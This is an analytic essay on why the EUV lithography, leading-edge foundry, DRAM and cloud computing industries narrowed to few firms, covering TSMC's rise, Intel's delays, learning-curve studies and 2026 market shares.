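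China is trying hardest to build its own EUV machines because it cannot buy them. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block sales, and ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The government is aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

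The team includes former ASML engineers, and the sources told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machine would have been almost impossible without them. An ASML engineer once told the founder of SMEE, a Chinese lithography company, that SMEE could not copy ASML's machines even with the blueprints. Both accounts suggest that much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers, some of whom a rival can hire. Good mirrors have been much harder to get. The project salvages parts from old ASML machines and buys others second-hand, but it still lacks optics as precise as Zeiss's.

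*China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex demonstrated a light source of just over 15 watts in October 2026, with 90 percent of its parts made in China. That is 6 percent of the power ASML needed for volume production, and not far above what Cymer had reached in 2013. The company expects to take another three to five years to commercialize it. The experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. They also suspect that the announcements are partly meant to weaken support for export controls and attract funding.

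China's record with older technology somewhat supports the doubters. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began producing its own immersion machines only in 2026. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the flagship Chinese model uses Zeiss lenses, which Zeiss sells only to ASML.

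Still, a Chinese supplier would have two advantages that Nikon lacked. It would know that EUV works, and roughly how. And as long as the export ban lasts, China's chipmakers will have to buy its machines even if they are much slower than ASML's, so the supplier would get the factory experience that ASML got from TSMC.

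## Leading-edge chip foundries, 1987 to 2026: from some two dozen makers to one leader

ASML has few customers for its EUV machines because few companies still make chips that need them. In the early 2000s about 26 companies made the most advanced logic chips, which do the computing in phones, PCs and servers. By 2020 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel did, and TSMC has since moved well ahead of the other two. Unlike them, it has never sold a chip of its own design.

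### How a foundry keeps its plant full

Until the 1980s, companies such as Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments designed their own chips and made them in their own factories, called fabs. A designer without a fab had to buy spare capacity from one of these companies, which put its own products first and might copy the design. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, noticed that talented designers stayed in their jobs because they could not raise the money for a fab. His account appears in *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American think tank generally sceptical of antitrust action.

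Chang started TSMC in 1987 with the backing of Taiwan's government. It made only chips that other companies designed, so its customers did not have to fear it as a competitor. Designers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm could pay for each wafer instead of building a fab. These "fabless" companies now make up about 90 percent of chip companies and earn a third of the industry's revenue (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*).

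The main advantage of a foundry is a fuller plant. SemiWiki estimates that about 60 percent of the cost of a leading-edge wafer is depreciation, the cost of the plant and its machines spread over their working lives. Suppose a wafer costs 100 when the plant is full, of which 60 is depreciation. If the plant runs at 80 percent of capacity, depreciation per wafer rises to 75 and the wafer costs 115. At half capacity, it costs 160.

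Pooling many designers' orders makes it easier for a foundry to stay near full capacity. Suppose one designer's orders typically swing by 30 percent from year to year. If 25 designers of equal size share a plant, and their orders rise and fall independently, their combined orders swing by only 30/√25, or 6 percent. The real benefit is smaller, because a recession or a slump in phone sales hits many designers at once.

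A foundry can also use a plant for longer than a company that makes only its own chips, which has to find its own uses for the plant as it ages. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, named by a nominal size such as 7 nanometres (nm). When the makers of the fastest chips move to a new node, designers of cheaper chips take over the old capacity. ICLE cites estimates that TSMC's most profitable node in 2024 was 7 nm, then about six years old.

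### Rock's law and the count of firms

According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip plant doubles about every four years. The figures below come from different sources and cover plants of different sizes, so they are only a rough guide:

| Period | Approximate cost of one leading-edge plant |
|---|---|
| Late 1960s | $4 million |
| Early 2000s | a few billion dollars |
| 2018 | over $10 billion |
| 2024 | $20 billion |

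The rise from $4 million in 1968 to $20 billion in 2024 is a little over 12 doublings, or one every four and a half years. After inflation, it is closer to one every six years. The earliest figure is from tmychow's *The Intelligence Consolidation*, the next from ICLE, the 2018 figure from AnandTech's *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*, and the latest from Bown and Wang (2024).

Competing at the leading edge takes more money than the price of one plant, because a foundry has to develop each new process and then build enough capacity to serve large customers. TSMC's capital spending was about $36 billion in 2022, $30 billion in 2023 and $29 billion in 2024. Since 2009, its capital spending has generally been between 30 and 50 percent of its revenue. It spent another $6.4 billion on research in 2024.

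People often illustrate the effect of these costs by counting the companies at each node. According to tmychow's essay, which gives no source for the count, 26 foundries produced chips at 130 nm in the early 2000s, and three did at 7 nm in 2020. ICLE prints a chart of the industry's evolution from 2002 to 2025 and credits it to the research firm Yole Group, but it isn't clear that Yole was the first to count.

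Most of the 26 must have been companies that made chips mainly or only for themselves, because only a handful of independent foundries ever worked at the leading edge. The 7 nm figure also makes sense only if it includes Intel, which made almost no chips for others in 2020 and called its equivalent process 10 nm.

The count therefore includes both competitors that gave up and companies that decided to buy their chips instead of making them. Companies in the second group usually became foundry customers when they stopped building new plants, which gave the remaining manufacturers more orders to spread their costs over.

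### GlobalFoundries stops at 7 nanometres

Companies usually left the leading edge by deciding not to develop the next process. Texas Instruments announced in 2007 that it would rely on foundries for its next digital processes. AMD spun off its fabs in 2009 as GlobalFoundries, funded mostly by Abu Dhabi. In 2015 IBM handed its chip plants to GlobalFoundries and agreed to pay it $1.5 billion to take them, evidently because IBM expected to lose more by keeping them.

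In August 2018 GlobalFoundries was close to production at 7 nm and was installing the first of two EUV machines. On 27 August the company announced that, under its new chief executive, Tom Caulfield, it was ending development of 7 nm and the nodes beyond it (GlobalFoundries 2018).

GlobalFoundries was too small for the next generation of chips. AnandTech estimated that a foundry in the EUV era would need either several fabs running the same process, at over $10 billion each, or one giant fab for over $20 billion. GlobalFoundries had a single leading-edge fab that could start 60,000 wafers a month. SemiWiki reported that it was installing only 15,000 wafers a month of capacity for 7 nm, while the average foundry fab using the same wafer size could process about 34,000. Small fabs cost more per wafer because some machines sit idle while others are at capacity.

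Low volume also raised the research cost per wafer. Suppose a process costs $3 billion to develop and sells for five years. A foundry that makes 15,000 wafers a month sells 900,000 in that time, so it has to earn about $3,300 per wafer to cover the research. A foundry that makes 100,000 a month needs only $500 per wafer.

GlobalFoundries had already spent much of the money for 7 nm, yet it abandoned the process instead of selling it and stopping afterwards. AnandTech's explanation is that a foundry cannot tell its customers it will stop after a certain node and still expect that node to succeed. Designers invest in a foundry's process partly because they expect to use the next one. Airlines avoided McDonnell Douglas in the 1990s for much the same reason.

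GlobalFoundries said publicly that too few customers needed 7 nm. Caulfield said in IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* that most designers wanted to get more out of each node before moving on. This was true of many designers but not of AMD, the company's former parent. AMD had already chosen TSMC for some of its 7 nm chips, and it moved the rest there after the announcement, as Connatser reported in *GlobalFoundries ceases all development on 7nm process* (2018). There was demand for 7 nm, but GlobalFoundries could not count on winning enough of it.

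GlobalFoundries put its engineers to work improving its 14 and 12 nm processes and set up a subsidiary to design custom chips. In IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries CTO on Why the Company Abandoned the “Bleeding Edge”*, chief technology officer Gary Patton described other projects that would get more money, including low-power chips built on an insulating layer and a type of memory that keeps its contents without power.

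GlobalFoundries is still the world's fifth-largest foundry. UMC of Taiwan, the fourth-largest, has also made money for years from older nodes. Both companies stayed in business after the threshold forced them from the leading edge. This broadly fits Shaked and Sutton's theory, which allows for a few leaders alongside many makers of plainer goods. UMC's profits are better than the theory suggests, probably because cars, appliances and power supplies do not need the newest chips.

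### How TSMC passed Intel

Intel had the best manufacturing process in the world for decades. It reached 14 nm before TSMC reached 16 nm. Its next process, 10 nm, was due around 2016 but did not reach high volume until 2019. In 2018, TSMC started volume production of 7 nm chips, which are about as dense as Intel's 10 nm chips.

ICLE blames the delay on Intel's decision to print fine patterns with several exposures on older machines instead of using EUV, but calls it a reasonable bet at the time, since EUV still had serious problems when TSMC and Samsung committed to it in 2014. The lack of EUV cannot fully explain the delay, because TSMC's first 7 nm process did not use it either. Intel had also tried to do more in one step, fitting about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as at 14 nm. EUV probably mattered more afterwards, as TSMC was using it in volume by 2020, while Intel's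 first EUV-made processors came out at the end of 2023.

TSMC also had a customer whose orders could fill new plants. In 2010 Apple was buying its iPhone processors from Samsung, a rival in phones, and approached TSMC as a neutral supplier. TSMC agreed to take half of Apple's order. It borrowed $7 billion, invested $9 billion and had 6,000 people working around the clock to get a fab running in eleven months. If Apple had changed its mind, TSMC would have been left with an expensive, idle fab. Instead, Apple placed large orders every year for iPhone chips made on TSMC's newest process.

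Intel made chips almost entirely for itself, so it had no comparable source of outside orders when its sales slowed. When its 10 nm process was late, its new products were too, and AMD gained ground with chips made by TSMC. Intel now has TSMC make some of its chips.

Intel's delay shows that even an experienced and very rich leader can lose its position. Unlike Lockheed, Intel had the money to keep going for years while it tried to catch up.

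### Yield and what foundries learn from it

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In a simple model, defects fall at random across the wafer, and a chip works only if none lands on it. Then

yield = e^(−A·D),

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of defects per unit of area, called the defect density. The effect depends heavily on the size of the chip:

| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
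|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

A wafer costs roughly the same to process whether or not its chips work. Lowering the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore cuts the cost of a working small chip by about a third and the cost of a working large chip by about 96 percent.

Engineers improve yield by running wafers, tracing defects to particular steps and adjusting the machines, so they learn more when they run more wafers. A foundry can start with small phone processors, which yield fairly well even on a new process, and use what it learns to make larger chips later. Apple's orders therefore helped engineers improve yield as well as bringing in revenue.

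Goldberg and colleagues tried to measure how much foundries learn in this way. They used a quarterly survey by the Global Semiconductor Alliance, a trade group, that asked fabless companies what they had ordered and paid. The survey has 17,089 responses from 2004 to 2019 and covers about a fifth of the wafers that fabless companies bought worldwide. The study leaves out memory chips.

The survey contains prices but not the foundries' costs. Goldberg and colleagues inferred the costs from a model in which each producer decides how much to sell, knowing that extra output now will make later chips cheaper. Following Irwin and Klenow's earlier work on memory chips, they let costs depend on a stock of experience,

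H = 1 + Y + α · (the producer's output on other technologies) + µ · (other producers' output on the same technology),

where Y is the producer's own past output on that technology. If α is above zero, experience with one technology helps with another. If µ is above zero, a producer also learns from its rivals.

They estimate a learning rate of about 22 percent and find substantial learning within each technology, across a producer's technologies, and across borders. The estimated rate is much smaller if they leave out cross-border learning. The results hold under different assumptions about how foundries compete.

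Cross-border learning can greatly reduce a leader's advantage. Suppose the leader has made 90,000 wafers with a technology and the follower 10,000. With a learning rate of 22 percent and no spillover, the follower's costs are about 2.2 times the leader's. If each firm also learns half as much from the other's wafers as from its own (µ = 0.5), the follower's costs are only about 22 percent higher than the leader's.

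Goldberg and colleagues suggest that this knowledge spreads in several ways. Designers order from foundries in several countries and take what they learn from one to another. Engineers change jobs, and companies license technology or invest abroad. Equipment makers sell improved machines to everyone, which also counts as a spillover in the model, although it is not quite the same as learning from production.

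The study's survey identifies the country of each foundry but not the company, so the model treats all of Taiwan as one producer. Learning that passes from TSMC to UMC would look like learning inside a single firm. The data end in 2019 and cover many older technologies, and foundries may guard their newest processes more closely. Goldberg and colleagues also cite Intel's 10 nm process as an example of successful learning, which is odd given how late it was.

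Still, the spillovers give reason to doubt that TSMC leads mainly because it has made more wafers. If rivals share much of the benefit of each other's production, learning alone should not have left so few of them. The cost of each new node better explains why so few firms remain. Learning probably matters more for which firm leads, especially since experience carries over from one node to the next.

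### What governments could and could not buy

State support helped create TSMC, the eventual leader. In the 1970s Taiwan set up a public laboratory and pilot plant, which developed chip technology with the American company RCA. TSMC and UMC grew out of that laboratory. South Korea and Japan also supported their chipmakers while they acquired foreign technology. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

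China has spent heavily but has had less access to that technology. Its main chip fund started with $47 billion in 2014. Relative to the size of its economy, China announced somewhat less support between 2010 and 2022 than South Korea, so Goldberg and colleagues do not consider it an outlier. ICLE reports that about a dozen prominent Chinese fab projects failed after spending an estimated $50 billion to $100 billion without earning any revenue. SMIC, China's largest foundry, is now one of the world's three largest, but it cannot buy EUV machines. Governments have been able to pay for new foundries but have not been able to buy the knowledge needed to run them at the leading edge.

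### Why designers stay with one foundry

Chip designers follow a particular foundry's design rules, which specify, for example, how narrow a wire can be and how close it can run to the next one. The foundry supplies these rules in a process design kit, along with models of how its transistors behave. It also offers libraries of small standard circuits that designers combine into larger ones.

Designers also license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores and the circuits that connect a chip to memory. The supplier has to adapt and test each block for each manufacturing process, and suppliers start with the foundry that has the most customers. If a block doesn't exist for a rival foundry, the designer has to wait for it, pay to have it adapted or design a replacement.

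To move a finished design to another foundry, a company has to redo the physical layout, order new masks, make test chips and check that they work. At the leading edge, this can take a year or more and cost a large part of the original design budget, which may itself be hundreds of millions of dollars. In the meantime, competitors may release a faster chip.

Apple's experience shows how hard it is to keep a second source, meaning another supplier that makes a buyer less dependent on the first. Apple approached TSMC in 2010 and sold the first iPhone with a TSMC-made processor in 2014. For a time it used both TSMC and Samsung, and its chip team found managing the two "nightmarish", according to an account quoted by ICLE. Apple then gave all the work to TSMC, with severe contractual penalties if TSMC failed to deliver. AMD, by contrast, has used three foundries, but for different products.

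ICLE argues that chip designers can still switch foundries, citing Xilinx's move from UMC to Samsung and TSMC, and the move of Huawei's chip company, HiSilicon, from TSMC to SMIC. The HiSilicon example is weak, because American export controls cut the company off from TSMC. The others are better evidence, but they also show that a foundry usually loses a customer when its technology falls behind or when it competes with that customer, as Samsung did with Apple.

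An airline that buys the next version of its existing jet saves on training and parts for decades, but a chip designer has to redo much of its work at every new node, even if it stays with the same foundry. Switching foundries therefore costs least when a designer is moving to a new node anyway, and that is when rivals have the best chance of winning customers. Those rivals still have to make up for TSMC's larger stock of tested circuit blocks and designers' familiarity with its tools.

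### TSMC, Samsung and Intel in 2026

TSMC had a record 72.5 percent of the pure-play foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The figure, from the research firm TrendForce, covers contract chipmaking revenue at every node, old and new. Despite the name "pure-play", it includes Samsung's foundry business. It must exclude the chips Intel makes for itself, because Intel's manufacturing arm would otherwise rank second.

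The ranking changes with the definition of the market:

| Market | Quarter of 2026 | TSMC | Samsung | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking (TrendForce) | Second | 72.5% | 5.9% | not in the top five |
| The same, plus all revenue of Intel's manufacturing arm | Second | about 66% | about 5% | about 9% |
| "Foundry 2.0", which includes advanced packaging (Counterpoint) | First | 38% | 4% | 6% |

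TrendForce's market shares give the foundry market a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of roughly 5,300, about the same as a market split between two equal firms. The comparison understates TSMC's position, because its rivals are much smaller than it is and many of them do not make leading-edge chips. SMIC, for example, had a 5.4 percent share and was catching up with Samsung, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Much of SMIC's growth came from chips for PCs and consumer electronics, power supplies for AI servers, and memory.

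TSMC's revenue rose 12.1 percent from the previous quarter to almost $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026). Demand for AI chips kept its 3, 4 and 5 nm plants full, and it received its first revenue from 2 nm. Samsung's foundry revenue rose only 1.8 percent, to $3.26 billion, and it lost market share because its rivals grew faster.

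TSMC cannot keep up with demand. By June, customers were waiting more than a year for 3 nm wafers, according to Tsai's *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year as Samsung faces Intel* (2026). Prices for leading-edge wafers have risen about 30 percent in two years, iNews24 reports in *삼성전자, 美 테일러로 파운드리 승부수…인텔과 맞불* (2026). Buyers who would prefer TSMC therefore have a reason to try another foundry.

Samsung has benefited most visibly. In July it agreed with Broadcom, which helps Google and other companies design their own AI chips, to pursue up to $200 billion of business by 2030. That figure is a ceiling and includes memory as well as contract manufacturing, so it does not show how much leading-edge work Samsung will get. Samsung expected the number of its 2 nm orders to more than double in 2026, and its lines at 8 nm and below were running at full capacity.

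Samsung is also opening a fab in Taylor, Texas, to make 2 nm chips for Tesla and others. It had planned to start operating the fab in November or December and to begin building a second one there at the end of the year. In 2025 it was about to delay the project for lack of customers, until Tesla placed a large order. In December 2026 Amazon and Google were also considering Samsung, according to *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026). Samsung's 3 nm process started with poor yields, so these buyers have good reason to wait for evidence that its 2 nm process works well.

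Intel has less business from outside customers than Samsung but has raised more new money. In August 2026 it sold $20 billion of new shares, up from a planned $15 billion, to pay for investment and day-to-day needs. A year earlier, the US government invested $8.9 billion, partly from grants it had already promised, for 9.9 percent of the company. Intel's manufacturing arm still lost about $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, down from $3.2 billion a year before. Most of the arm's $5.8 billion in revenue came from other parts of Intel.

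Intel has also struggled to decide how much to build. It cancelled fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity, as James describes in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (2026). A foundry has to order its plants years before it knows who will use them, so it can plan too much capacity and then too little within a few years.

### The dispute over Intel's 14A

Intel's latest process in production is 18A, roughly equivalent to 2 nm. Intel began mass production in late 2025 and was the first of the three to supply power through the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signals on the front. Few outside customers wanted 18A, so Intel is counting on its next process, 14A, to succeed as a foundry. It said in 2025 that it might cancel 14A if it could not find a major customer.

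Expectations differ on when Intel's 14A will be ready. In July 2026, an analysis by Luke Lin, reported in DIGITIMES, which covers Taiwan's technology industry, concluded that TSMC's lead at 2 nm was widening and that 14A would slip beyond 2030. Lin drew on a report from an American brokerage (Chang, *TSMC's 2nm lead widens, Intel 14A slips beyond 2030*, 2026). Two weeks later, Intel committed to volume production in 2028 (Shilov, *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*, 2026).

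The two dates may partly refer to different things, Intel's own chips and those of outside customers. Intel plans to begin trial production of its own chips in the second half of 2027, according to TechNews' *亮眼獲利提供充沛資金，英特爾提前 intel 14A 製程於 2028 年量產對抗台積電* (2026). It could therefore mass-produce its own 14A chips in 2028 and still make few for outside customers until much later. An outside customer that has not yet chosen 14A would first have to design and test its chip and order capacity.

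Some evidence supports Intel's date. Its chief financial officer said defects were falling faster than expected and faster than in any process since 22 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*. In September, TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm* (2026) reported that all eight companies were evaluating the process. But a large buyer can evaluate a process cheaply, and may do so partly to get better terms from TSMC. Intel was also years late with 10 nm and cancelled a later process, 20A, so its forecast deserves some scepticism until customers commit to large orders.

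### Can each new node reset the lead?

Some critics see TSMC's position as a settled monopoly. The American Economic Liberties Project, which favours stronger antitrust enforcement, says the chip industry has become too concentrated and blames exclusive deals, patent abuse and weak enforcement, among other causes. ICLE disagrees, seeing each node as a new race that the leader can lose and high profits as the temporary reward for a risky investment. ICLE's shorter summary, *Why Chipmaking Defies Old Antitrust Rules*, goes further, saying that leadership resets with every cycle.

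ICLE wrote the longer paper to warn against antitrust policy based on market shares. Co-author David Teece developed the theory of "dynamic capabilities" that the paper uses to explain TSMC's success. Intel's fall is still strong evidence for the paper's argument. Samsung also improved its 5 nm process enough to win some orders from Qualcomm, although TSMC had been six to nine months ahead.

Other parts of ICLE's evidence are weaker. ICLE shows that the list of the ten largest chip companies changed a great deal between 1980 and 2020, but the list includes designers and memory makers, so much of the change has little to do with who could manufacture at the leading edge. The paper also reports that TSMC can reuse 85 to 90 percent of its production tools, along with its accumulated knowledge, when it moves to the next generation. A rival with less suitable equipment and less experience therefore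 starts at a disadvantage. ICLE itself expects the number of firms to keep falling.

TSMC has led at 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm. A new node gives Samsung and Intel a chance to win customers, but neither has regained the lead. No company that gave up the leading edge has yet returned to it, though ICLE mentions reports that UMC may.

A challenger to TSMC could hardly support itself on the profits from contract chipmaking. ICLE puts the cost of Samsung's Taylor site at around $37 billion, nearly three years of its foundry's revenue at the 2026 rate. TSMC's revenue exceeds that amount in a single quarter. Samsung can keep investing because it also sells memory chips and phones. Intel can because it sells its own processors and has raised money from shareholders and the US government. Their survival at the leading edge depends on how long this other funding lasts.

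## Memory chips and cloud computing, 1980 to 2026: high capital costs with three leaders

Airliners, EUV machines and leading-edge chips all require enormous investment, and each industry narrowed to one or two leading firms. But people cite these industries together because they narrowed, so they are not evidence of how often high-cost industries do. Suppose 100 industries need billions of dollars for each product generation, and ten of them narrow to one or two firms. Someone who studied only those ten would find high costs every time and might conclude that high costs always have this effect, when 90 of the 100 industries did not narrow.

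Memory chips and cloud computing also need vast investment, yet each still has three leaders, so high capital costs alone are not enough to narrow an industry to one or two firms. Comparing these two industries with the ones that did narrow helps identify what made the difference. Adding two hand-picked cases is still not enough to estimate how often industries narrow this far.

### From 32 memory makers to three

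DRAM (dynamic random access memory) is the working memory of computers and phones. Its makers need expensive factories and a new manufacturing process every few years. Siebert and Zulehner, in *The Impact of Market Demand and Innovation*, treat the investment in each generation as a sunk cost that a maker has to earn back to survive. They had no direct data on that cost, so they inferred it from when firms entered, how much they produced and when they left.

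*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) lists 32 companies that sold DRAM on the open market between 1974 and 1992, with an average of 18 making each generation of chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments made all seven generations but have since left the business. Today's leaders, Samsung, SK hynix (then part of Hyundai) and Micron, started making DRAM later than those four.

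Many of the others sold or merged their memory businesses. Texas Instruments sold its business to Micron in 1998, Hyundai took over LG's in 1999, and Hitachi and NEC combined theirs to form Elpida. Two large makers then failed when excess capacity drove prices down. Qimonda, which the German chipmaker Infineon had spun off in 2006, filed for insolvency in January 2009 after a rescue plan involving public money fell through. Elpida received about 30 billion yen of public capital that year, but filed for bankruptcy in February 2012 with debts of about $5.5 billion. Micron bought it in 2013, which left three large makers.

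A glut is dangerous for memory makers because most of a fab's cost is already sunk. Each maker keeps producing as long as the price covers its materials and wages, so the price can stay below full cost until one of them runs out of cash. Even a bankruptcy may not reduce the industry's capacity much, because a competitor can buy the failed company and keep its fabs running, as Micron did with Elpida's main fab.

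### Learning within a generation, but little between them

DRAM has a steep learning curve. As much as 90 percent of a new chip's early output can be faulty, but the failure rate can fall below 10 percent as engineers refine the process. To measure this learning, Irwin and Klenow used quarterly figures on average prices and each company's shipments from 1974 to 1992. The chips ranged from 4K (about 4,000 bits) to 16M (about 16 million bits).

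They had no figures for costs. Instead they assumed Cournot competition, in which a company with a larger market share must have lower costs, and worked backwards:

cost = price × (1 − share/1.8),

where 1.8 is the percentage by which total sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. A company with 20 percent of the market then has a cost equal to 89 percent of the price, and a company with 10 percent has a cost equal to 94 percent. "Cost" here means the cost of making one more chip, minus what the experience will save later.

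The estimated learning rates averaged about 20 percent. A company learned roughly three times as much from a chip it made itself as from a chip a rival made, with no clear difference between domestic and foreign rivals. But a company's rivals together had usually made more than three times as many chips as it had, so more than half of its experience came from them.

As with foundries, these spillovers shrink a leader's advantage. If the leader has made 30 million chips, a follower 10 million and everyone else 60 million, the estimates imply that the follower's costs are about 11 percent higher than the leader's, compared with 42 percent without spillovers.

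Experience making one generation of chips also gave companies little help with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful carry-over in only two of seven cases, from 4K to 16K chips and from 256K to 1M. Seven companies entered the market and five left between the 16K and 64K generations, and another four entered and three left between 64K and 256K. A leader could therefore lose most of its learning advantage every three to five years. Goldberg and colleagues found much more carry-over between foundry technologies, although their study covers a later period and measures learning by country, not by company.

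Some of the DRAM estimates change a lot under different assumptions. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to change steadily over time for reasons other than learning, the learning rate for 1M chips fell from 18 to 1 percent, and the rate for 4M chips rose from 19 to 32 percent. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later study of DRAM, finds less learning once it accounts for companies making several products at once. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes chipmakers' learning to deliberate work on yields, and finds that some knowledge is lost when a process moves to another plant. If learning comes from deliberate work, a rich newcomer can speed it up by hiring more engineers, which would weaken the leader's advantage further.

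The data also end in 1992, when DRAM still had many makers. This kind of learning can hardly explain why so few remain, since rivals also benefited from it and little of it carried over to the next generation of chips. The rising cost of fabs and new processes is a better explanation.

### Why buyers can keep several suppliers

Industry standards fix the connections, voltage and timing of ordinary DRAM, so a computer maker can use chips from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron in the same product. After testing each maker's chips once, it can divide its orders by price. Because buyers can add a supplier so easily, even a small DRAM maker can sell its output at the market price. A chip designer, by contrast, has to redo much of a design to change foundries.

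Interchangeable products can also lead to ruinous price wars, as they did for Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. Competition is milder in DRAM because capacity is limited. Suppose buyers want 100 units and three makers can produce 40, 30 and 25. If the largest maker cuts its price, it still sells only 40 units and earns less. To drive out the others, it would first have to add 60 units of capacity, one and a half times what it has, and the others would keep selling in the meantime.

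This protection works only when capacity is tight. Between 1978 and 1992, chip plants of all kinds ran at only 43 to 78 percent of capacity, according to industry figures that Irwin and Klenow cite. Qimonda and Elpida both failed when there was too much capacity.

### CXMT and the shortage of 2026

China's CXMT, founded in 2016 with backing from the city of Hefei, has become the fourth-largest DRAM maker. It had less than 1 percent of the market in 2023, according to Financial News (2026). The table shows market shares since 2025 for all DRAM and for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside an AI processor. The figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) and, for the third quarter of 2026, from 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

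| Share of revenue | All DRAM, Q2 2025 | All DRAM, Q3 2026 | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 15% | 33% |
| SK hynix | 39% | 29% | 64% | 50% |
| Micron | 22% | 21% | 21% | 18% |
| CXMT | 4% | 9% | not listed | not listed |

On the third-quarter shares, DRAM as a whole has a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of about 2,800, equivalent to between three and four firms of equal size. HBM is more concentrated. Akimitsu puts its index at 4,174 using 2025 shares, and the shares for the second quarter of 2026 give about 3,900. HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM. It is also less interchangeable, because each maker's stacks have to pass long tests with a particular processor. Still, Counterpoint expects Samsung to overtake SK hynix in HBM in 2027.

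CXMT has grown during a severe shortage. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, but the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4 percent, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). CXMT's gross margin was almost 90 percent. The three leaders are moving to more advanced products, and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that smaller makers such as Taiwan's Nanya are filling the resulting gaps in the supply of older products.

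The boom has made it easier for a fourth maker to cover its fixed costs. In the simple entry model, each of four equal firms earns a sixteenth of what buyers spend, before fixed costs. Buyers were spending on DRAM at an annual rate of nearly $800 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $170 billion in the same quarter of 2025. A fourth firm could therefore cover fixed costs of up to $50 billion a year at the 2026 rate, but only about $11 billion at the 2025 rate. CXMT is smaller than the model's fourth firm, so it can cover less, but the shortage has raised its limit in the same way.

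CXMT's share fell from 10 to 9 percent in the third quarter, and Counterpoint thinks it could fall further as rivals ship more of their newest HBM. But CXMT can afford to expand. It listed its shares in July 2026, and by early August investors valued it at about $545 billion, according to Chen (2026), *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier*. Most of the industry's large new fabs will not open until 2028. If they create another glut, it will show whether the DRAM market can support four large makers.

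### Cloud computing

Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage from their own data centres. The three largest have led the market for years. In the table, the 2021 figures come from ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market* and the later ones from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Both sources use data from Synergy Research Group.

| | Q3 2021 | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
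|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33% | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| Customers' spending in the quarter | $45 billion | about $108 billion | $168 billion |

Akimitsu gives cloud computing a concentration index of 1,410, which matches the three leaders' shares in the third quarter of 2025. The same calculation gives about 1,590 for 2021 and 1,290 for 2026. These calculations leave out smaller companies, but the next six would add only about 50 points in 2026. Concentration has fallen while the market has almost quadrupled. Akimitsu cautions that revenue is only a stand-in for the computing capacity each company owns.

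TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the major cloud companies' capital spending will grow by 98 percent in 2026 and another 50 percent in 2027, to almost three times its 2025 level. Memory accounts for 47 percent of that spending in 2026 and a projected 68 percent in 2027. On those figures, spending on everything else would fall by about 9 percent in 2027, so part of the growth reflects expensive memory rather than more data centres.

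Most of this money buys capacity, and a company needs capacity roughly in proportion to its sales. Suppose a market needs 100 data centres at $2 billion each, and every provider must also spend $10 billion on software. One provider would spend $210 billion. Three would spend $230 billion, less than 10 percent more, because they would split the 100 data centres between them and duplicate only the software. By contrast, three makers of competing airliners each have to pay for a whole design.

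Changing cloud provider is expensive because a customer has to move its data, retrain its staff and rewrite any software that relies on the old provider's own databases and tools. But these costs help Google as well as Amazon keep existing customers. They also matter less for new projects, and the market has doubled in two years, so providers can win a lot of business without taking existing work from a rival.

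*AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that all three leaders were short of capacity in October 2026. When the largest provider has no computers left to rent, a customer that cannot wait has to go elsewhere. A smaller provider can then fill its data centres without offering a lower price or a better service.

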